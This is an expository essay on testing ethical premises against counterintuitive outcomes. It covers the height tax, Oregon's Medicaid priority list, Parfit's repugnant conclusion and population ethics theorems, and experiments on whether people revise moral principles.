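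A second response is that the argument for the tax omits a political risk. Once governments tax height, they may collect more personal information and tax people for more of their characteristics. Mankiw and Weinzierl answer that tax systems already take account of children, marriage and disability, and this hasn't happened. A utilitarian could add that tall people would resent the tax, and that a benefit of $80 per person is small compared with widespread resentment. But this objection depends on how people feel. Someone who would still oppose the tax if tall people didn't mind paying it is rejecting the value premise.

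The third response adds a principle that economists call horizontal equity, the equal treatment of equals. Two men with the same earning capacity should pay the same tax, even if one had a better chance of acquiring that capacity because he is tall. This would explain why people accept tax relief for the disabled but not for the short. A disabled person usually has the disadvantage that the relief is meant to offset, whereas a short man may only belong to a group that has it on average. The economist Louis Kaplow has asked why this kind of equality deserves protection. It is based on only one respect in which people are alike, their ability, and treating everyone within each ability group identically means giving up gains for the average person.

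Finally, one can replace the utilitarian framework. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick hold that taking justly acquired property from some people to give it to others violates their rights, which rules out a height tax along with most other redistribution. Mankiw and Weinzierl think it is far from clear what a libertarian theory of the best tax would look like. A more egalitarian framework would not help, because the height tax follows from any theory that judges taxes only by people's well-being and does not favour the better-off. So if the verdict against the height tax is right, it also counts against many of utilitarianism's closest rivals.

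Mankiw and Weinzierl also looked for the best height tax that leaves nobody worse off than under the height-blind schedule. The one they found is tiny: on average, the medium group pays $4.15 a year, the short receive $2.90 and the tall receive $2.37. They believe that most people would be comfortable with a larger tax of this kind if one were possible and people understood it. If they are right, horizontal equity doesn't explain, or doesn't fully explain, why people reject the original height tax, since a strict rule of equal treatment also forbids a height tax that harms nobody. People would instead be objecting to sacrificing the tall for the sake of the short. This is a guess about public opinion that a survey could test.

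Later tax theorists have tried to revise the premise to account for such objections. Weinzierl revived an old principle, equal sacrifice, under which taxes should reduce everyone's well-being by the same amount. Two men with the same wage and income then pay the same tax whatever their height. The principle alone is too strong for most people, because it rules out subsidies to the poor. If well-being is the logarithm of income, for example, equal sacrifice requires everyone to pay the same percentage of their income. Weinzierl therefore combined it with the utilitarian aim. In survey results he published in 2014, most respondents rejected several tax policies that pure utilitarianism implies and preferred ones that gave some weight to equal sacrifice.

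Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed a more flexible repair in 2016. They judge a tax reform by directly specifying how much society values another dollar for each person. These weights can depend on whether the tax system has treated that person unequally. With suitable weights, a height tax is acceptable only if tall people also gain from it, which matches Mankiw and Weinzierl's guess about the public. But an economist can choose weights to fit almost any verdict, so forbidding the height tax is little evidence for a set of weights unless those weights also give acceptable results in cases that nobody used to choose them.

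### Oregon's price for a year of health

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 1989 Oregon's legislature decided to extend it to about 118,000 more residents and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. It created a commission of eleven volunteers, including five doctors and four consumers of health care, to rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would then fund the list from the top until the money ran out.

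The commission's first method ranked treatments by what they cost for each year of good health they produced. In outline, the formula was:

cost per well-year = cost of treatment ÷ (gain in health score × years the gain lasts)

The gain in health score is a patient's expected score with treatment minus the expected score without it. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) explains how to find each expected score by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The values came from an adapted version of the Quality of Well-Being scale, which runs from 0 (death) to 1 (good health).

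*Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a 1992 evaluation by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, gives an example with the scale's original Californian weights. Someone has a cough, spends most of the day in bed and cannot do their usual work. From a score of 1 for full health, the weights subtract 0.257 for the cough, 0.077 for being in bed and 0.061 for the lost work, which leaves 0.605. A treatment that restored this person to full health for two years would produce 0.79 well-years, so a $790 treatment would cost $1,000 per well-year. Oregon replaced the Californian weights with ratings that 1,001 of its residents gave by telephone.

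The resulting list embarrassed the commission. Baron and Ubel (2001) report in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* that surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, a potentially fatal pregnancy outside the womb, ranked about the same as dental caps for teeth with exposed or nearly exposed pulp. Cheap and effective treatments for minor problems ranked above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the plan, mentions misaligned teeth from thumb-sucking as one such minor problem.

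It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose that a dental cap costs $40 and an operation for ectopic pregnancy costs $4,200, and that they bring these benefits:

| | Dental cap | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in health score | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Years the gain lasts | 4 | 48 |
| Well-years | 0.32 | 33.6 |
| Cost per well-year | $125 | $125 |

The operation does 105 times as much good and costs 105 times as much, so the formula ranks the two treatments equally. Under the formula, saving one woman's life is no better a use of money than providing caps for 105 people.

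But a tie on the list is not in itself a terrible outcome. If the budget covers both treatments, both kinds of patient get what they need. A woman would go without surgery only if the money ran out between the two entries. The legislature had not yet decided how much to spend. People who saw caps beside appendectomies probably thought the list ranked patients' problems by how much they mattered, but the formula was meant to show where the next dollar would do the most good.

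### The duty to rescue, or bad data

Two doctors published opposing explanations in 1991. David Hadorn, in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*, blamed the value premise. He argued that people feel a strong duty to rescue anyone whose life is in danger, and do not think any number of small benefits to other people can outweigh it. A list based on cost-effectiveness will therefore offend them no matter how good its data are. David Eddy, in *Oregon's Methods*, asked whether cost-effectiveness analysis had failed, and pointed to faulty data and the way the commission had defined treatments and their costs.

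The data had many flaws. The commission first reviewed medical research but found few conclusive studies of how well treatments worked, and even fewer of what happened to untreated patients, so it asked doctors to estimate the results. For each treatment, they could describe death, full recovery and at most three other outcomes, each with one main symptom. The evaluation that accompanied the Office of Technology Assessment's *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) found the information on outcomes inadequate for ranking services.

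The health scores were doubtful too. Under the Californian weights, wearing glasses lowers a person's score by 0.101, so ten people who wear glasses for a year lose slightly more in total than one person who loses a year of life. Having warts or pimples lowers the score by 0.186. Hardly anyone would accept these trade-offs if asked about them directly. Oregon's own respondents rated wearing glasses close to perfect health, but they also used a rating scale, and such scales tend to exaggerate minor conditions. Baron and Ubel cite a study in which people rated a harmless cyst on the hand, with mild pain about once a month, at 92 on a scale from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). Taken literally, this rating implies that curing thirteen such cysts would do more good than saving a life.

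If exaggerated ratings explain the anomalies, better ratings should produce a list that people accept. Baron and Ubel tested this in one of three online experiments. For each of sixteen treatments, such as wart removal, insulin for diabetes and emergency care for heart attacks, they asked 74 people how many lives saved would be as attractive as treating 100 people. This type of question makes people compare patients directly, and some researchers had recommended it for setting priorities. Baron and Ubel then divided each person's answers by the cost of the treatments and showed that person the resulting list.

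People still wanted to change it, and they mostly moved expensive treatments up. The average correlation between a treatment's cost and a person's wish to move it up was 0.43, compared with 0.40 for a list based on ordinary ratings. Showing how many patients the same money could treat made no difference. (Baron and Ubel left out about a quarter of the participants, who seemed to have misunderstood the question about lives, but the results were similar with them included.)

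This seems to support Hadorn, since better measurement did not remove the objection. Baron and Ubel offer another explanation, which they call the prominence effect. When people choose between options, they concentrate on the feature that seems most important and neglect the others. In an earlier experiment, most people preferred a road safety programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million to one that saved 30 lives for $12 million. Other people, asked how many lives the expensive programme would have to save to be equally attractive, usually gave a number above 100, which implies that they considered the cheaper programme better. Someone who reads a list of treatments may similarly concentrate on a condition such as a heart attack and neglect the cost of treating it.

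Baron and Ubel found signs of this even when participants had already taken cost into account. In their first experiment, 70 people rated each treatment together with its price, then saw the treatments listed in the order of their own ratings. Two-thirds wanted to change the order, again tending to move up treatments with high costs or large benefits, though the correlations were weak, at about 0.1. Participants had also given price very little weight in their ratings, since a tenfold increase in price lowered a rating by only about 2.5 points out of 100. That may help explain why people made far more changes in the later experiment, where the list ranked treatments by benefit divided by full cost.

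The experiments show that people's judgements about lists conflict with their judgements about treatments, but not which judgements are mistaken. Someone who believes in a duty to rescue could say that the participants noticed something in the list that they had missed in the rating task. Baron and Ubel accept that such a duty may also play a part. They also note that their lists were hypothetical and that their participants may not resemble the citizens who complain about real lists.

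### What Oregon changed

The commission gave up the formula and sorted treatments into seventeen categories. The first contained treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery, such as appendectomy. Maternity care came second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery came third. The last contained treatments that do little or no good. To rank the categories, each commissioner scored them on their value to society, their value to a person who might need the treatments, and their importance to a basic package of care. Within a category, the commission ordered treatments by net benefit, without dividing by cost.

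The commissioners then moved entries by hand if a position seemed unreasonable to them. They considered cost, public health and the consequences of leaving a condition untreated. Many of these moves had nothing to do with rescue. For example, where the treatment of a severe illness ranked above the care that would have prevented it, they put prevention first.

DiPrete and Coffman conclude that such a formula can measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. This isn't quite right, because the health scores were supposed to measure importance. Either the scores were inaccurate, as Eddy's diagnosis suggests, or importance is something other than a gain in health, as Hadorn thought. The commission's new method didn't depend on knowing which explanation was correct.

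In 1992 federal officials refused to approve the plan because they thought the telephone survey might have built prejudice against disabled people into the ranking, which would conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the commission had to remove the survey results and could consider only whether a treatment prevented death and what it cost. The commission complied reluctantly and relied more on its members' judgement.

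A later revision makes it harder to believe that the first list was missing the duty to rescue. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) describes the revised method, which took effect in 2008 and emphasizes prevention and managing chronic disease. It gives maternity and newborn care a weight of 100, prevention 95 and the treatment of fatal conditions only 40, the sixth highest of nine categories. A fatal condition can still score well, because the formula multiplies the category's weight by points for factors such as suffering and lost years of healthy life, and by the treatment's effectiveness. Cost only breaks ties. DiPrete and Coffman expected the new order to leave the set of unfunded treatments virtually unchanged at the same budget. Most of the treatments that moved were ones Oregon would have paid for anyway.

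### Whether the blame was well placed

The arguments for the height tax and the Oregon list both combine a premise about maximising well-being with factual assumptions, but the assumptions behind the height tax are much better supported. Suppose that the value premise starts with a probability of 0.8 in each case and that the rejected outcome is certainly unacceptable. The link between height and pay is well established, and the case for the tax held under every change of settings that Mankiw and Weinzierl tried, so its factual assumptions might deserve a probability of 0.95. The probability of the value premise then falls to about 0.17. If the chance that Oregon's costs, outcomes and health scores were all roughly right was only 0.1, the probability of the value premise falls only from 0.8 to 0.78.

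On these figures, Oregon's officials gave up a premise they had little evidence against. They had a budget to allocate and couldn't wait for years of medical research, so dropping the formula may have been a sensible way to get an acceptable list. But it left open whether cost per well-year is a bad standard or Oregon had measured it badly. The height tax is a much better test of its premise. Its weakness is that the verdict rests on the first reactions of people who have never encountered such a tax and may laugh at it because it is unfamiliar.

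Baron and Ubel recommend that when a list looks wrong, people repeat the procedure behind it with more care and additional checks, rather than rearrange the entries by intuition. In Oregon, that would have meant correcting the costs and the exaggerated scores for minor conditions, running the formula again, and checking whether dental caps still ranked beside surgery for appendicitis.

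## Very large populations and the reliability of intuitions

Oregon's commissioners could blame bad data for a list they disliked. The philosopher Derek Parfit stipulated all the facts in his best-known objection to utilitarianism, published in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), so we can't blame the data there and have to reject either the value premise or the verdict.

Suppose we can measure well-being on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. Lives above 0 are worth living, and lives below 0 are worse than no life at all. We can then compare two worlds that contain different people but are otherwise alike.

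| World | People | Well-being of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| Z | 2,000 billion | 1 | 2,000 billion | 1 |

Utilitarianism, as defined so far, ranks worlds by their total well-being, so it ranks Z above A. Population ethicists call this way of ranking worlds the total view. It implies that however happy the people in A are, a world with enough lives "barely worth living" is better, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, many philosophers agree with him that it is unacceptable, but they have found it surprisingly hard to find a theory that avoids it without implying something just as bad.

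The height tax and Dasgupta's savings rates could not have revealed this problem because both calculations hold the population constant. When the number of people is fixed, the world with the greatest total also has the greatest average.

### Replacing the total

Judging worlds by their average well-being puts A far ahead of Z, but it also leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that adding people in torment can be better than adding people with good lives. Suppose world A will gain either a million people in torment, at −100, or a billion people with good lives, at 50. The first group would lower the average from 100 to 99.98 and the second would lower it to 95.45, so adding the first group is better on this view. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, shows that some version of the sadistic conclusion follows from any theory that gives the average any weight. The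 average view also makes the value of having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which Parfit thought absurd.

Another repair subtracts a critical level, say 10, from each life's well-being, so that a life counts as an improvement only if it is above that level. A life at 1 then counts as −9, and Z scores −18,000 billion. But ten billion people in torment at −100 would score −1,100 billion, so their world would be better than one of 123 billion people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. Some defenders of critical levels accept this.

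A third repair lets each additional happy life add less value than the one before, so that the total value of happy lives can never exceed some ceiling. Huemer borrows an objection to this from the philosopher Richard Sikora. Imagine repeatedly adding one person at −10 along with a million people at 10. If unhappy lives keep their full weight and the ceiling is 1,000 billion, the world becomes bad overall once it contains more than 100 billion unhappy people, even though each of them lives alongside a million happy people.

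Jan Narveson held that one world can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Nobody in A would be better off in Z, and the people who exist only in Z have no level of well-being in A to compare, so Z isn't better than A. An ugly consequence of this view is that a change that slightly benefits everyone alive but also creates ten billion people in constant agony is worse for no one.

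### Mere addition

Each of these theories might have failed because its author chose the wrong formula, but Parfit also had an argument that doesn't rely on a formula. It starts with A and adds 990 billion people at level 1, a step he called mere addition. The new people have lives worth living and nobody else is affected, so it is hard to see how the world could have become worse. If everyone then moves to level 2, the total rises from 1,990 to 2,000 billion, the average rises slightly, and inequality disappears, which seems to be an improvement. If the first change didn't make things worse and the second made them better, the final world can't be worse than A.

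That is weaker than the repugnant conclusion, which says that the large world is better. Parfit thought that the enlarged world might fail to be worse than A without being at least as good as it. Huemer closes this gap by also making the original people slightly happier. With his populations multiplied by ten thousand, the worlds are:

| World | People and well-being | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
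| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 101 and 990 billion at 1 | 2,000 billion | 2 |
| E | 1,000 billion at 3 | 3,000 billion | 3 |

He uses three premises. First, a world becomes better if everyone in it benefits and people with worthwhile lives are added, so A+ is better than A. Second, a world becomes better if total and average well-being rise and well-being becomes more equal, so E is better than A+. Third, "better than" is transitive, so E is better than A. The same steps work however good the lives in A are and however low the level of well-being in E, provided that E has enough people.

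Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that A+ is the worse world, even though the original people gain from the change and the new people would be glad to exist. Rejecting the second premise apparently requires thinking that equality is bad in itself. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, reject transitivity instead. The standard objection is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she started with, but less money.

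### Arrhenius's theorem

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several results of this kind from increasingly weak assumptions. *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) shows that any theory that ranks populations by well-being and meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) proves that no theory can meet all five of the conditions below, which are stated roughly. The last column gives a view that violates each condition.

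| Condition | What it requires | A view that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than anyone in the other, it is better | A world is better only if it is better for someone |
| Non-extreme priority | A slight gain for one person doesn't outweigh the fall of enough others from excellent lives to barely good ones | The worst-off person always comes first |
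| Non-elitism | A slight loss to one well-off person is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to almost the same level | No number of lesser lives equals one of the best |
| Weak non-sadism | Some number of terrible lives is so bad that adding any number of good lives would be no worse | The average view and the critical-level view |
| Weak quality addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones | The total view |

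The proof chains together small trades that non-elitism permits, each accepting a small loss at the top in exchange for gains to many people below. A long enough series of these trades replaces a few excellent lives with a great many mediocre ones, which the other conditions forbid. Arrhenius also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive and that a finite number of small steps leads from any level of well-being to any other.

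Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) say in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that theorems like this one appear to show that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. The theorems don't show which one, so the tracing-back step can't identify the false belief, even though there are no factual assumptions to complicate it.

However, the conditions may not be equally secure. Weak non-sadism looks undeniable to someone who thinks that adding good lives never makes a world worse. But someone who has given up that belief to escape Parfit's argument thinks that adding enough barely good lives can make an excellent world worse. She may not find it incredible that they could worsen it more than a fixed number of terrible lives would.

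### Rejecting, accepting or setting the test aside

Those who reject the total view can strengthen their case by adding suffering to the comparison. A world with 3,000 billion lives at level 1 and ten billion people in torment at −100 has a total of 2,000 billion. That is twice the total of A, so the total view prefers this world to A, where everybody flourishes. Arrhenius calls this the very repugnant conclusion and points out that someone could accept the original conclusion and still reject this one, because they give suffering more weight than happiness. In the original comparison everyone in Z has a life worth living, and a defender of the total view can say that we merely fail to appreciate so many modest goods. In the new comparison the defender must also claim that these goods make up for the torment of ten billion other people.

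Parfit looked for a replacement in lexical superiority, the view that no quantity of a lesser good is as valuable as enough of a higher one. He defends this view in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit 2016), and decades earlier he had suggested that no amount of lesser music could make up for the loss of Mozart's. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on down. Somewhere on this list, one composer's music would have to be lexically superior to the next composer's, and that is hard to believe of any two neighbours.

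Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion, and has an argument for it that doesn't rely on mere addition. Suppose that eating a sandwich and watching a music video would each give Sue a well-being of 10 for five minutes, and that neither affects her enjoyment of the other. Enjoying both at once gives her 20 for five minutes. Enjoying one after the other gives her 10 for ten minutes, which seems just as good. It seems equally good if Sue has the video and Mary, who is just like her, has the sandwich. So twice as many people at half the level is at least as good, and repeating the step leads from A to something like Z. The argument requires that a life be worth the sum of its moments, and that creating Mary for five minutes be as good as giving Sue five more minutes. Critics who think long friendships and finished projects matter as wholes will deny the first claim, and many people will deny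 the second.

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö also accepts the conclusion, partly because he thinks that even privileged people in rich countries typically have lives only just worth living. If he is right, lives in Z resemble those his readers already know and rarely regret. He also proposes comparing the worlds by asking whether you would give up a guaranteed life in Z for a small chance of a life in A and a large chance of ceasing to exist, rather than asking which world you would prefer to live in. With the numbers above, the chance of a life in A would be one in 200. The gamble's expected well-being is 0.5, compared with 1 for Z, and most people would probably not take it.

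A third response is to stop requiring theories to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Twenty-nine philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö, took this position in a short joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that implying the conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate, that the number of plausible theories that imply it is no reason to doubt ethics itself, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They did not endorse the conclusion, and they disagreed about why theories need not avoid it.

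One of their reasons is that the average view doesn't really avoid repugnant implications. Suppose that 1,000 billion people already live at −1, and we can add either the population of A or that of Z. Adding A brings the average to 0, while adding Z brings it to 0.33. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the 2,000 billion drab lives. If rival theories all have some repugnant implication of this type, we can't choose between them by rejecting those that have one.

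Another reason is that a population like Z's may never be possible, so theories that disagree about it might agree on every actual policy. This helps a government choosing a policy, but the total view is meant to cover every possible world, so its defenders can't dismiss Z for being unrealistic.

Late in life, Parfit also described his earlier reasoning about the conclusion as a "mistake". Zuber and colleagues quote him as saying that we can't justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible. Taken literally, this goes too far, because it would also forbid Moore's appeal to his hands. Whether a conclusion's implausibility is a good enough reason to reject an argument depends on how far we can trust our sense of what is implausible.

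### How much the verdict can bear

Suppose someone gives each of Huemer's three premises a probability of 0.95, and treats the premises and the verdict that E is not better than A as independent. The four claims can't all be true. The table shows how her probabilities for them change once she notices this, for three initial levels of trust in the verdict.

| Verdict at first | Verdict afterwards | Each premise afterwards |
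|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

In the first row, nothing distinguishes the verdict from the premises. In the last row, she should accept the outcome. Most of the useful work on the repugnant conclusion is therefore about how reliable the verdict is, and critics have raised several specific doubts about its reliability.

The first comes from the economist and philosopher John Broome, who argues that beyond a certain size, we imagine all large numbers in much the same way. We know that 2,000 billion is two hundred times 10 billion, but picturing either feels the same. Since the case for Z depends entirely on its size, our reaction would be the same whether or not size makes Z better, and so would be worthless as evidence.

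Huemer adds that people are bad at compounding small quantities. Most people guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be less than a hundred feet thick after being folded in half fifty times, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. In one study, people were more willing to wear seatbelts when they heard their lifetime risk of injury than when they heard the tiny risk per trip. Someone who is sure that no number of barely good lives could equal A may be making the same error.

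A defender of the verdict can reply that no number would be enough, however large, and that she can judge this without estimating or picturing one. But people are equally confident that no number of mild headaches is as bad as a death. Huemer, following Alastair Norcross, points out that they also oppose drastic cuts in the speed limit, which would save lives but cause inconvenience. Their choices suggest that they don't believe the general claim.

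Shrinking both worlds would separate the effect of large numbers from other causes. Ten people at 100 have a total of 1,000, and 2,000 people at 1 have a total of 2,000. Both populations are easy to imagine, so if people rejected the larger one as firmly as they reject Z, their difficulty with billions couldn't explain it. Huemer reports something like the opposite result for a single life. Some people feel that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy, but the feeling weakens when they compare one second of ecstasy with a thousand years of mild pleasure. He concludes that we misjudge whatever is too long to grasp. The shift supports his conclusion but doesn't establish it, because another explanation is that a second is too short to hold anything that makes ecstasy worth having.

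The next doubt is that no one can reliably imagine the lives in Z, which are at exactly level 1. Real lives mix many kinds of good and bad, and we could easily imagine one at −1 by mistake. Repeated across 2,000 billion lives, that small error changes the total from 2,000 billion to −2,000 billion, and anyone who imagined such a world would be right to reject it. Simplifying the life doesn't help much. If it contains only a constant mild pleasure, we think of how bored we would be, although boredom is not part of the description.

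Finally, people may ask themselves which world they would rather live in. Everyone would rather live in A, but that preference depends on one person's level of well-being and ignores how many people have it. Tännsjö's gamble also considers only one's own prospects, but its odds take the number of people into account.

Huemer offers five signs that an intuition needs revision: it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, there is a credible account of how people might have formed it by mistake, independent arguments count against it, nothing else supports it, and there is a natural explanation of why the opposite would be true. He thinks the verdict against Z shows all five. The first sign is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the verdict conflicts with the three premises taken together, each premise also conflicts with the other two and the verdict. The second sign best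 distinguishes the verdict from the premises, because there are specific reasons to expect errors about trillions of barely good lives, and it is harder to name one for transitivity.

These doubts reduce the evidence against the total view, but they don't support that view. Someone who discards the verdict about Z still needs a reason to prefer the total view to, for example, a critical-level view.

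### Where intuitions come from

Other critics distrust our moral judgements about cases of every kind because of where those judgements come from. In 1974 Peter Singer suggested that our particular moral judgements may derive from "discarded religious systems", from warped attitudes to sex, or from customs that helped groups survive in conditions that no longer exist. If so, he thought, we would do best to forget them all and start again from principles as close to self-evident as we can find.

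The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that quick emotional reactions generally produce the judgements that conflict with utilitarianism, while slower, controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones. People took longer to reach utilitarian answers when he and his colleagues gave them a distracting task. Like Hare, Greene doubts our automatic reactions to unfamiliar problems, and a choice between populations of billions is unfamiliar. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene discuss many ways in which people's moral psychology departs from what utilitarianism prescribes. But a critic of utilitarianism would expect such departures too, so listing them doesn't show which side is wrong.

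The influences that Singer suspects of distorting intuitions also have little to do with Z. Religious customs and taboos about sex might well explain a verdict on contraception, but it isn't obvious how they would make someone prefer ten billion flourishing people to 2,000 billion drab lives. Broome's explanation is better evidence because it applies to this particular judgement. If people discarded all their judgements about cases, they could no longer use simulated outcomes to correct any value, including the false ones that Singer wanted to remove.

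The usual reply to both men is that general principles rest on intuitions as well, since nobody has observed that well-being is good or that everyone's counts equally. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, go further and argue that our attraction to universal principles also has a suspicious origin. People often slide from true generalizations like "ducks lay eggs", which is true although male ducks don't, to false universal claims like "all ducks lay eggs".

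Young children already show this tendency. In one experiment, three-year-olds agreed that all books have colour pictures as often as they agreed that books have colour pictures. In another, four-year-olds saw pictures of invented animals, such as eight "gorps", six of them with curly hair. They agreed that all gorps have curly hair in 51 per cent of trials, but that all of *these* gorps have curly hair in only 21 per cent. The children understood the word "all" and could see the exceptions. Adults did not make this mistake in these studies, but Lerner and Leslie argue that they do in harder cases, including moral principles. For example, "lying is wrong" is true even if some lies are fine, and it can make "lying is always wrong" feel true.

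The principles behind the repugnant conclusion could have the same defect. "Adding a worthwhile life makes the world better" sounds right, but perhaps because we read it loosely, as a claim that allows exceptions. Huemer's argument needs it to hold without exception, even for the 990-billionth life at level 1. Similarly, expected winnings were a sensible price for ordinary gambles before anyone thought of the St Petersburg game. A principle that people have checked only on families and villages may fail for populations of trillions, and we can't use our verdicts about such populations to check it.

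So the debunking arguments weaken both sides, though not always equally. Transitivity seems to follow from the meaning of "better", while the addition premise looks more like a loose generalisation. Someone who thinks the verdict is too weak to refute the addition premise can still be uncertain about that premise.

### What surveys find

Philosophers usually report their own intuitions about populations and assume that others share them. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. They asked whether people weigh happiness and suffering equally, whether they attend to total or average well-being, and whether they count people who do not yet exist.

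In the first three experiments, participants thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. This fits the idea that suffering has extra weight, which is one way to reject the very repugnant conclusion. In two experiments about creating new people, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, so they did not share some philosophers' view that adding a happy person is morally neutral.

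The remaining four experiments compared totals with averages, and participants cared about both. They cared enough about averages to prefer adding suffering people to an already miserable world, as long as the newcomers were less miserable than the rest. If a million people live at −100, adding another million at −80 raises the average to −90 but increases total suffering by 80 per cent. The preference for the better total grew stronger when Caviola and colleagues prompted people to reflect.

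This bears on Broome's and Huemer's doubts. Huemer suspected that our reactions to imagined worlds mostly follow how well off the average person is. The miserable world tests this suspicion, because judging by the average there gives an answer that hardly anyone would defend on reflection, yet participants followed the average anyway. At least some of the resistance to Z could have the same source. But the total also influenced participants, so they did not ignore numbers entirely.

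*Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017), by the economist Dean Spears, used questionnaires to study whether people think a larger population with good lives is better. It experimentally varied the population size in the options and found that, on average, participants were more likely to choose an option when its population was larger. Many participants, though not all, thought a larger population could be strictly better when average well-being fell only slightly or not at all. Their answers also varied with how the question was put. Someone can prefer a larger population with a slightly lower average and still reject Z, where the average falls from 100 to 1.

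In *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the 2022 experiments, one of the researchers warns against basing policy on such reactions. Most participants had never thought about the questions before, their answers were often inconsistent and depended on the framing, and some changed their minds after reasoning more carefully.

Agreement in a survey is good evidence only if the people who agree could have made different mistakes. If thousands of participants all find large numbers hard to imagine, their agreement is like that of thousands of people reading the same faulty thermometer. The joint statement by Zuber and colleagues has a related limit. Its signatories reached the same conclusion for different reasons, which gives some protection against a single shared error, but they were people willing to sign, not a random sample of the profession.

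If moral truth is independent of us, disagreement shows that some people are wrong, and a verdict that changes with the wording can't be reliable under every wording. If truth is instead what we would endorse after full reflection, the shift towards totals matters more than the first answers, because it gives a little evidence of where reflection leads. But a brief prompt in a questionnaire is far from full reflection, and it may only have encouraged people to calculate the total. Critics of the total view dispute whether the total is the right thing to consider.

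## Experiments on whether people revise their principles

Rejecting an outcome can correct a value premise only if people are willing to revise the premise. Psychologists test this by asking people how strongly they believe a principle, giving them a case where it requires something they will probably reject, and then asking again.

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied participants' belief in a utilitarian principle that they strongly endorsed. In two experiments, participants considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority of people thought it inappropriate to maximize total benefit. (One dilemma of this kind is whether a surgeon should kill one patient for his organs to save five others.) Afterwards, participants believed the principle less, and the change persisted for several hours.

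Participants could have accepted the outcome and kept the principle, but one imagined case was enough to make them trust the principle less. The drop is hard to interpret, because people may agree to a universal claim while thinking of a looser one, as Lerner and Leslie found with children and curly-haired gorps. Someone who agrees that we should always save the most lives may be thinking of lifeboats and ambulances. The surgeon case then shows her that the sentence covers more than she meant, and she lowers her rating without changing any belief she held. This would still be a useful correction to the stated premise.

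A second problem is that the experimenters chose a case that counts against the principle. If they had asked about the rule that one must never kill an innocent person, and then presented a case in which killing one would save a million people, belief in that rule would probably have dropped too. A drop in belief after one such case shows that people respond to counterexamples, but not that the principle is worse than the alternatives.

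### Reasons and wavering

Giving people reasons seems to change their minds much less. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then evaluated reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. Those who saw only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small, and most people in every group kept their decision. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably.

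The two findings are compatible because the experiments used different measures and challenged different things. A rating can show a small loss of confidence that a choice between two options would miss. Horne and colleagues set a principle against a verdict on a case, and people's confidence in the principle fell. Stanley and colleagues challenged decisions about cases directly, and most of those decisions did not change. Both results would follow if people hold their verdicts on cases more firmly than their principles.

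Verdicts also changed little overall in *Just wrong?*, a study in non-Western samples of moral dumbfounding, in which people stand by a judgement they can't give reasons for. In one part of the study, 181 people judged several scenarios and later judged them again. The share who called the act wrong went from 69.1 to 68.0 per cent in a trolley case and from 63.5 to 60.2 per cent in a case of incest. These totals can hide individual changes, since people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out.

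Tracking individuals reveals more movement. Rehren (2020) asked 241 people about the same six dilemmas three times, about a week apart, for a Duke University master's thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*. In each dilemma, someone could save a group of people by causing one person's death. On average, 14 per cent of participants switched sides between the first and second rounds and 12 per cent between the second and third. In the surgeon case, only 6 per cent switched each time. In a case where poisonous gas will kill five workers unless someone redirects it towards one, 20 per cent switched between the first two rounds.

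These participants were given no argument between rounds, so an experimenter who records judgements before and after presenting one should expect about one participant in seven to switch anyway. Most of the switches don't look like reasoned changes of mind, because those ought to last, and participants who switched in the second round had nearly eight times the odds of switching again in the third. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to switch than others.

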